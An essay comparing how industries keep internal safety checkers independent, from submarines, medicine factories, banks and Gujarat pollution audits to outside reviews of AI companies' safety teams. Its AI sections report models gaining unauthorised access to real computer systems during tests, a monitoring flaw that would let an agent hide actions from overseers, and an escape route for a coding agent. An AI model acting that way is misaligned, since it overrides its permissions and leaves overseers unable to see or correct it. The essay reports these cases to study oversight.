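SUBSAFE's record is the most impressive of these, but it is weaker evidence than it looks from the raw numbers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful" because the Navy used to lose a submarine every two to three years, but that average includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost three, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so something certainly improved. But submarines also improved in ways unrelated to SUBSAFE, and Britain and France, which have their own safety rules, haven't lost a submarine at sea since 1951 and 1970 respectively.

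A narrow purpose also makes a safety programme's record look better, because accidents outside that purpose aren't counted. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped it because repairs would have cost too much. The loss doesn't count against SUBSAFE's record because fire is outside the programme's scope. Similarly, the loss of Thresher doesn't count as a reactor accident, though the submarine might have survived if its reactor had kept running.

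Long runs of success can happen by luck. The shuttle flew 87 times without a fatal accident between Challenger and Columbia. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* points out that it had two fatal accidents in 113 flights. If every flight carried that average risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was about one in five ((1 − 2/113)⁸⁷ ≈ 0.21). NASA's managers had taken this run of luck as a sign that foam was harmless.

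Even 7,000 reactor-years without an accident leave some doubt about safety. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its risk at about 3/n per trial, with 95% confidence. For naval reactors, that limit is about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years. The Navy has about 100 reactors, so its record can't rule out one accident every 23 years. This is still far better evidence than any AI company has. A company with 20 releases and no catastrophe could rule out only a risk above about 14% per release, and its next model would probably be more capable than its earlier ones.

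Accidents are also a late sign of problems. By the mid-1980s, more than 20 years after Thresher, no certified submarine had sunk, but the Navy had seen a number of failures in SUBSAFE components. It sent auditors and a group of senior engineers to examine how shipyards were applying the rules. According to Sullivan, they found clear signs of complacency. The Navy responded by strengthening the programme and its audits.

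## Safeguards in companies outside AI

Medicine makers and banks resemble AI companies more than armed forces do, because they lose sales when a product is delayed. Like AI companies, they pay the people who check their work. But they have long-established regulators, who can read the checkers' records and close a factory or restrict a bank.

### The quality unit in American medicine factories

Drug factories work in batches that may contain hundreds of thousands of tablets. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a US federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" each batch and its ingredients, containers and labels. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect quality, so production managers can't loosen a test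 because a batch has failed it.

eCFR's *Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve a batch's production records before the batch is released. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, such as an unexpectedly small yield, even if it has already shipped the batch. It must also find out whether other batches have the same problem.

The unit therefore has a veto over the production department. It is also close to being the sole approver, because for most medicines nobody outside the company examines a batch before patients take it. This is less risky because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has already approved the medicine and its specifications, and the unit only has to judge whether the batch matches them. An AI safety team that reviews a new model has a harder judgment to make. It is closer to deciding whether a new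 drug is safe at all, which the FDA doesn't leave to the manufacturer.

#### Inspectors and courts

The law treats a medicine as "adulterated" if the factory broke the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself. FDA inspectors give the company a written list of the faults they find. The agency can then publish a warning letter, block imports or go to court.

Executives can be personally liable too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. The statute he was convicted under also covers medicines. Such prosecutions are rare, but they give senior managers a reason to want a quality unit that reports problems to them.

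For much of the past decade, the most common citation at drug factories in the FDA's yearly counts has been that the quality unit's duties were not in writing or that staff did not fully follow them. *21 CFR 211.22(d)*, a guide to that rule from a consultancy called the FDA Group, lists this among "trending problem areas". The ranking is hard to interpret because inspectors concentrate on factories that worry them, and a citation may concern missing paperwork or a unit that gave in to production managers. Still, it suggests that many companies give their quality units the required powers without making sure the units use them.

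In November 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded and torn records at an Indian factory owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals, and described a "cascade of failure" in its quality unit. The factory, which had supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in American hospitals, stopped production, and many hospitals ran short the following year. Outside inspection exposed a failed internal check, but much of the harm fell on patients. A regulator that knows this may hesitate to act against an important supplier.

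### The EU's Qualified Person

European law makes a named individual responsible for each batch of medicine. A manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with the practical experience the law requires. Before a batch can go on sale, a Qualified Person must certify that it meets the manufacturing rules and the terms on which regulators authorised the medicine. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidelines.

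Nobody can watch every step of production. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a summary of the guidelines, explains that Qualified Persons must see to a few duties themselves but can delegate the work behind 21 others. They may rely on the company's quality system for these if they have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", so they must check the system as well as read its documents. Where several sites share the work, Qualified Persons at each site can confirm their own part, but one must certify the finished batch. This makes it harder for each checker to assume that another has done the difficult part, as happened with the Nimrod.

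EU countries must make sure that Qualified Persons carry out their duties, and can suspend one as soon as proceedings for neglect begin. National laws may add criminal penalties. Britain kept the system after leaving the EU. An inspector at its medicines regulator, the MHRA, writes in the agency's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017) that an inspector's job includes inspecting the sites that certify batches as well as manufacturers and importers.

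The company still employs or hires the Qualified Person and can end the arrangement. But the Qualified Person has something to lose that the company doesn't control. Let J be the cost of losing the job, L the cost of losing the right to practise, and p the chance that inspectors catch a false certificate. Ignoring any other rewards and penalties, refusing to sign a bad batch is the better choice financially if

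pL > J, or equivalently p > J / L

Suppose a licensed professional would lose $50,000 in pay if fired for refusing to approve an unsafe product, and $1 million if caught approving it and barred from practising. Refusing is then the better financial choice as long as the chance of detection is above 5%. An AI safety specialist has no professional licence to lose, so the loss from being caught is much smaller and the employer's threat has more influence on the decision.

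A personally liable reviewer who could lose a career over a bad batch, but gains nothing from a good one, may reject usable batches. Executives may also find it convenient to have one person to blame. The threat of liability is weaker when violations are less likely to be detected, which depends on how often and how thoroughly inspectors check.

### Chief risk officers and model validators in banks

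A bank's chief risk officer measures risks across the whole bank, proposes limits and warns senior managers and the board when the bank is close to a limit, but doesn't approve every loan or trade. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to have such an officer. The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the chief executive can't easily keep bad news from the board.

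A chief risk officer can act as a safeguard only if somebody holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review also found that the bank had changed a model assumption, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller without reducing it.

#### The 2011 guidance on models

Banks use statistical models to set prices, estimate losses and decide how much capital they need. The people who build a model have reasons to think well of it, and traders may prefer whichever model lets them trade more. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) therefore said that validation, which means testing whether a model does its job, should generally be done by staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result. If developers did some of the validation, an independent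 person had to review their work critically and do further checks.

The Federal Reserve's guidance called for banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve warned that validation was especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

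This guidance was already in force when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty risk model in 2012. The case shows that validators can follow a sound principle on paper and still give in to people who want a quick answer. Independent validation may still be useful, since nobody counts the bad models that validators stop.

#### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means that reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. But it now puts the rigour of a validation ahead of the "organizational structure" of the risk department, and it no longer calls for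 reviews at least once a year.

There is a good argument for this change, because a separate validation team that doesn't understand the model adds little, and a small bank may have only a few people who could understand it. But rigour is harder for outsiders to check than an organisation chart, because they have to repeat part of the work. A bank that wants a weak review may therefore find it easier to defend one under the new wording.

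The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. Like other exemptions for urgent work, this one could easily widen.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which regulators describe as new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to decide on their own controls for them. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public comments on how banks use such systems. AI companies can adopt banks' principle of independent validation, but US bank regulators have not yet worked out how to apply it to the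 kind of model these companies make.

### Did stronger risk management help in 2008?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) tested whether banks with powerful risk managers came through the financial crisis in better shape. It covers 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

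They used public filings to score each company's risk management on six items for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four items concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. They combined the six items into one index using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

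The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the whole period.

Companies that scored well in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk, and high scorers also had fewer bad loans and better shareholder returns. Their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average, but average profits were low in those years, so a modest difference looks large as a percentage.

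The link also held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with 5% lower tail risk when comparing different companies, and 13% lower when comparing the same company across years. For a typical company, this means losing about 4.4% or 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. That reduction is useful, but it wouldn't save a bank that had made a disastrous bet.

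#### The problem of cause

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire strong risk managers, who could then get credit for the banks' caution. But a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk manager first, which would make risk managers look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that banks have lasting cultures and are slow to learn from a bad experience.

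Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a culture that never changes, but it can't rule out that a new chief executive cut risk and promoted the risk officer at the same time. So the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, and still found that higher scores went with lower tail risk. The method assumes that changes at similar banks affect a bank's later risk only through its own risk management, which is plausible but hard to test. The researchers concluded that strong risk managers probably do restrain risk-taking, but that this effect is very difficult to separate from changes in a bank's appetite for risk.

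The study is also less clear about how risk managers helped. High-scoring banks at first appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the result was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the biggest banks' very large holdings.

When the researchers split the index into its two parts, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with a better board committee, while the risk officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. This is only suggestive, because neither part alone had a significant link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. But an AI company that appoints a prestigious safety officer and leaves the board uninformed may be neglecting the more useful safeguard. High pay is also a doubtful sign of independence, because a very well-paid officer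 has more to lose by annoying the chief executive.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on capture comes from an experiment on factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The safeguards looked strong. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

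Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, had to accept four changes:

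- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

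The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks put the true figure at 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks legal without being suspiciously good. Only 19% belonged in that range.

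| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

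In Gujarat, misreporting fell quickly when the incentives changed, and the low audit prices suggest that much of it had been deliberate. Don Moore and colleagues argue that conflicts of interest bias auditors without their noticing. The experiment is weaker evidence about this unconscious bias, and therefore about AI safety staff who sincerely share the builders' view of a model.

#### What the plants did

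Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

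The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest reports probably changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

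#### Which change mattered?

All four changes were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But reports were already more truthful in the first year, when there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy. Auditors may still have feared losing future work, or most of the benefit may have come from removing the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor.

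Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Re-checks alone do little if a lenient auditor still wins more customers, and a higher fee alone is just extra income for an auditor who keeps cheating. They also caution that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the design. According to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes, the regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reported that auditors would be assigned at random and could not have financial links to the projects they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring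 efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) found that companies could still hire auditors themselves for some purposes, and that the rules left payment to later guidelines.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt several of these safeguards on its own. It could give its safety team the same control of tests and pass marks that a quality unit has, and require a complete record before each release. It could also have tests repeated by people who did not design them, and let its safety chief report to a board committee as well as the chief executive.

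A company can assign reviewers at random, but this is awkward when it launches only a few major models a year and has perhaps three people who understand biological risks. Random assignment would be more practical for smaller decisions, such as changes to filters or new internal uses of a model, which happen often enough for a pool of reviewers to share. Someone outside the product division should make the assignments, because managers could otherwise keep redrawing until they get a reviewer they like.

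A central fund is much less useful inside one company, because the safety team's money would still come from the company's sales even if the board fixed the team's budget in advance. To copy Gujarat fully, several AI companies would have to pay into a fund that an outside body controls, and that body would have to choose the reviewers.

Paying testers for accuracy depends on knowing the right answer. An engineering college can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can directly measure how much a model would help a terrorist. A company could pay testers according to how well their results match a second team's, though both teams might then learn to give the expected answer. It would be better to plant known faults, for example by training a model to hide a particular ability and checking whether the testers find it. This would measure how well they find planted faults, which may be easier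 to find than natural ones.

Other parts inherently need an outside body. A company can't give its own reviewers a licence that they would fear losing more than they fear losing their jobs. It also can't credibly promise to punish itself when a re-check finds a false report.

### Safeguards by channel and cost

The table sets each safeguard against the channels of capture in Boeing's case. Most of them narrow a channel without closing it completely.

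| Safeguard | Channel it narrows | Cost in time | Cost in money | Needs an outside body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality unit that controls specifications and records | Control over thresholds; dependence on builders for information | Every batch waits for a review | Permanent staff and laboratories | No, but inspectors keep it honest |
| Licensed signatory, such as the Qualified Person | Dismissal; future careers | Every batch waits for a certificate | Scarce specialists; some good batches lost to caution | Yes |
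| Risk officer who reports to the board | Dismissal; managers who withhold bad news | Little | A senior salary and supporting staff | No |
| Validation by people who did not build the model | Shared outlook; control over thresholds | Delay before first use | A second group of experts | No |
| Random assignment of reviewers | Choice of lenient reviewers | New reviewers must learn the product | Small | Not for internal reviewers |
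| Flat fee from a central fund | Pay and budgets | None | In Gujarat, nearly double the old fee | Yes, if it is to be independent of the company |
| Random re-checks | False reports; rushed work | None if done after release | About 20% more testing if one test in five is repeated | Preferably |

Re-checks are easily worth the effort where a mistake can be reversed, because they need not delay anything. For a model that anyone can download, the re-check would have to come before the release and would therefore delay it.

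The cheapest safeguards may achieve little on their own. Random assignment costs almost nothing, but a randomly assigned reviewer can still take favours if nobody repeats the tests. In Gujarat, the full set of safeguards cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

Concern about future careers is the hardest source of influence to remove for risk officers, validators and quality units. A Qualified Person is less exposed to it, because other manufacturers need someone with the same qualification, which an employer can't take away. Strong competition among AI companies for safety specialists gives some specialists similar freedom, but they would have less of it if the companies stopped hiring or came to prefer people who rarely object.

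## Outside checks on the safety teams of AI companies

Regulators inspect the work of internal checkers at banks and drug companies. AI companies have had almost no such oversight, so any check on a safety team has to come from the company's own auditors, reviewers it invites in, its staff, or a few new laws. The people who do these checks differ greatly in what they can see and publish, and hardly any of them can stop a release.

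### Internal audit

Internal auditors are well placed to examine a safety team because they can read internal records and they report to the board instead of management. According to Schuett, they could help AI developers by finding risk management practices that don't work, giving the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receiving complaints from whistleblowers.

An internal auditor would check whether the testers used a sound method, whether their results reached the decision-makers, and whether anybody overrode the rules, but would not usually test a model. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, though well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors in the first place.

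Schuett concedes that senior managers may capture auditors, that audits add friction, and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. This last problem seems especially serious for AI, because few people have both trained as auditors and learned how a model might hide an ability from its testers.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that a company employ its own head of audit and hire outside specialists for technical work. The head of audit would see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would see only what they needed, perhaps in a secure room or for a limited time.

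Gomez and colleagues also compare what auditors could examine. An audit of the model itself, such as checking whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can really do, gives the most direct evidence of danger. It is also the most expensive, delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. An audit of governance would cover release gates, how staff escalate concerns, and the power to override a decision. They expect this kind to be cheap and to stay valid for longer, since the rules about who decides rarely change.

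An outside audit of a safety team may soon be out of date. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its safety staff that July. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could arrive after three models had already launched. They therefore recommend checking different things at different intervals, with rapid reviews as one option.

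### The 2025 scoring of safety frameworks

Few AI companies had promised anything like internal audit by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for a commitment of the highest standard. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

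Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance, the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%, the widest gap in any area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted good governance practices that already exist in other industries, whereas proper ways to measure some AI risks may not exist yet.

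The scores on independent oversight were particularly low:

| Commitment | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | Seven at 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Nine at 10% or below |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
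| No interference with outside reviewers' findings | None | All twelve at 0% |

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good habits and a vague document would score badly. A high score can also overstate a safeguard. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, though its leadership can decide without the group. Microsoft's 50% for internal audit is based on a reference to its general corporate auditors, who may or may not look at AI risks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third overall.

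Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The zeros for non-interference are also partly out of date, because Anthropic has now given up its veto over some outside findings.

### Outside review and staff complaints at Anthropic

An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the public version has large cuts and the model is "highly capable". A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

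The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. They assess its evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the cuts to the report, including whether any of the missing material bears on their disagreements. They have to protect secrets such as a model's design, but may otherwise publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

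Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the outside reviewers' recommendations. Risk Reports don't come out with every launch, so the reviewers will often be assessing models that people already use.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval of reviewers guards against the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because the Trust could refuse a reviewer who seemed too friendly to Anthropic. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, so the Trust apparently can't insist on a tougher one the company hasn't proposed.

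Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and record what it finds. The board gets a quarterly summary of complaints, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public.

A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also reach a board member, but the rule does not specify who investigates it. The officer's duties include "receiving and addressing" reports of breaches, so if a complaint is not about the officer, they might investigate it even when it concerns a release they approved.

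### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside organisation. It first reviewed a full risk assessment by the company in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) includes METR's comments and a review by two other Anthropic employees.

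In May, a later review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. In response, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR revised its review to take account of them. But the review came about three months after the report, too late to influence the decisions the report was meant to justify.

#### The October review

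Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on how it had trained the models to behave.

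This reassurance is fragile because every new model is likely to be more capable. The METR team called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included only in the private version made the team think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

METR's team worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight. The team could judge whether the company's evidence supported the company's conclusion, but could not independently establish that the evidence was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it cut nothing. METR made small changes after the company's comments, but did not alter any conclusion.

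#### The November review and the research threshold

*METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* was based on much better access, including to a private version of the report and extensive other data. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

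At the same time, METR published a longer study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

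Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. With an estimate of about two and a range of 1.3 to 3, people could honestly disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic must also compare the new rate with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much, which may be a harder test than METR's comparison.

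The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. Anthropic judges for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and its best-informed outside reviewer thinks it may have been wrong. The Trust could request a review regardless of Anthropic's judgement.

A few days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 without concluding that they had crossed its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that after METR's findings the company could not be confident the models were below the threshold, but acknowledged that METR's highest estimate was for a different internal model, though one of similar ability. METR had no power to delay the launch while the question was unresolved.

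Readers outside the company are in an even weaker position. Anthropic cut some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. METR was free to disclose the cuts, but the public has to trust METR's account of what those findings implied.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

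#### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that staff could share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

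Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. These terms are much better than the ones METR agreed to earlier for the October misalignment review.

The terms of METR's employee-level access at Anthropic apparently took some negotiating. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

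Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators with a middle level of access will see more and can publish without approval. So far, only METR has employee-like access.

#### A missed incident

Outside access helped in one case before METR had found anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

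Anthropic found a gap in its own investigation because it had to prepare a complete file for an outside organization, METR. In August, staff assembling the records noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

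Embedded evaluators must also rely heavily on the company because there are too many records for them to read. Six people who each read 200 records a day for 250 working days would get through 300,000 in a year, less than 0.1% of the total, so they need software to choose what to read. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated filter picked out 9.2 million records and Claude reviewed those, so a model that hid its misbehaviour well might have escaped detection there too.

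#### How independent is METR?

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic effectively. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a company's employees might have to withdraw from auditing it.

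Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, which answer part of this criticism. The company has given up its veto and requires evaluators to be financially independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people at METR who could notice if the team had grown too close to Anthropic.

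METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, which is some evidence against capture. Both of its autumn reviews nevertheless agreed that the risk was low. Those reviews can't settle whether METR has been captured, because an honest reviewer would write that if it were true, and a reviewer who wanted to be invited back might write it too.

The arrangement's weaker point is METR's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, but none of the terms Anthropic has announced would prevent it from ending METR's access.

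#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI tried something similar for three weeks from 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI computers off the premises.

External evaluators found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to escape its security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

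OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could cut sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. The pilot shows that two outsiders can find serious problems in three weeks. But it took place before September, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise of lasting access.

Google and Meta have also let METR look at some of their practices. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. This assessment became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

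### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would make outside checks common practice. It has four layers: model controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for parts of the accord. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

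The accord leaves open how much power the internal team should have. It does not specify whether the team can stop a release or only report a faulty control, or who can appoint and dismiss its head. A company could presumably comply with either a team that reports to the head of research, has no budget of its own and advises the chief executive, or one that has a veto and reports to the board.

The companies will also hire the auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The January standards could correct some of this if they cover who chooses and pays the auditors and what the auditors may publish. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government. Those relations matter, since an export-control directive temporarily took Anthropic's best models off the market in June.

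### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has refused.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that all of it is adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose how to organise this assurance. Somebody has to provide it, but not necessarily a conventional internal audit department.

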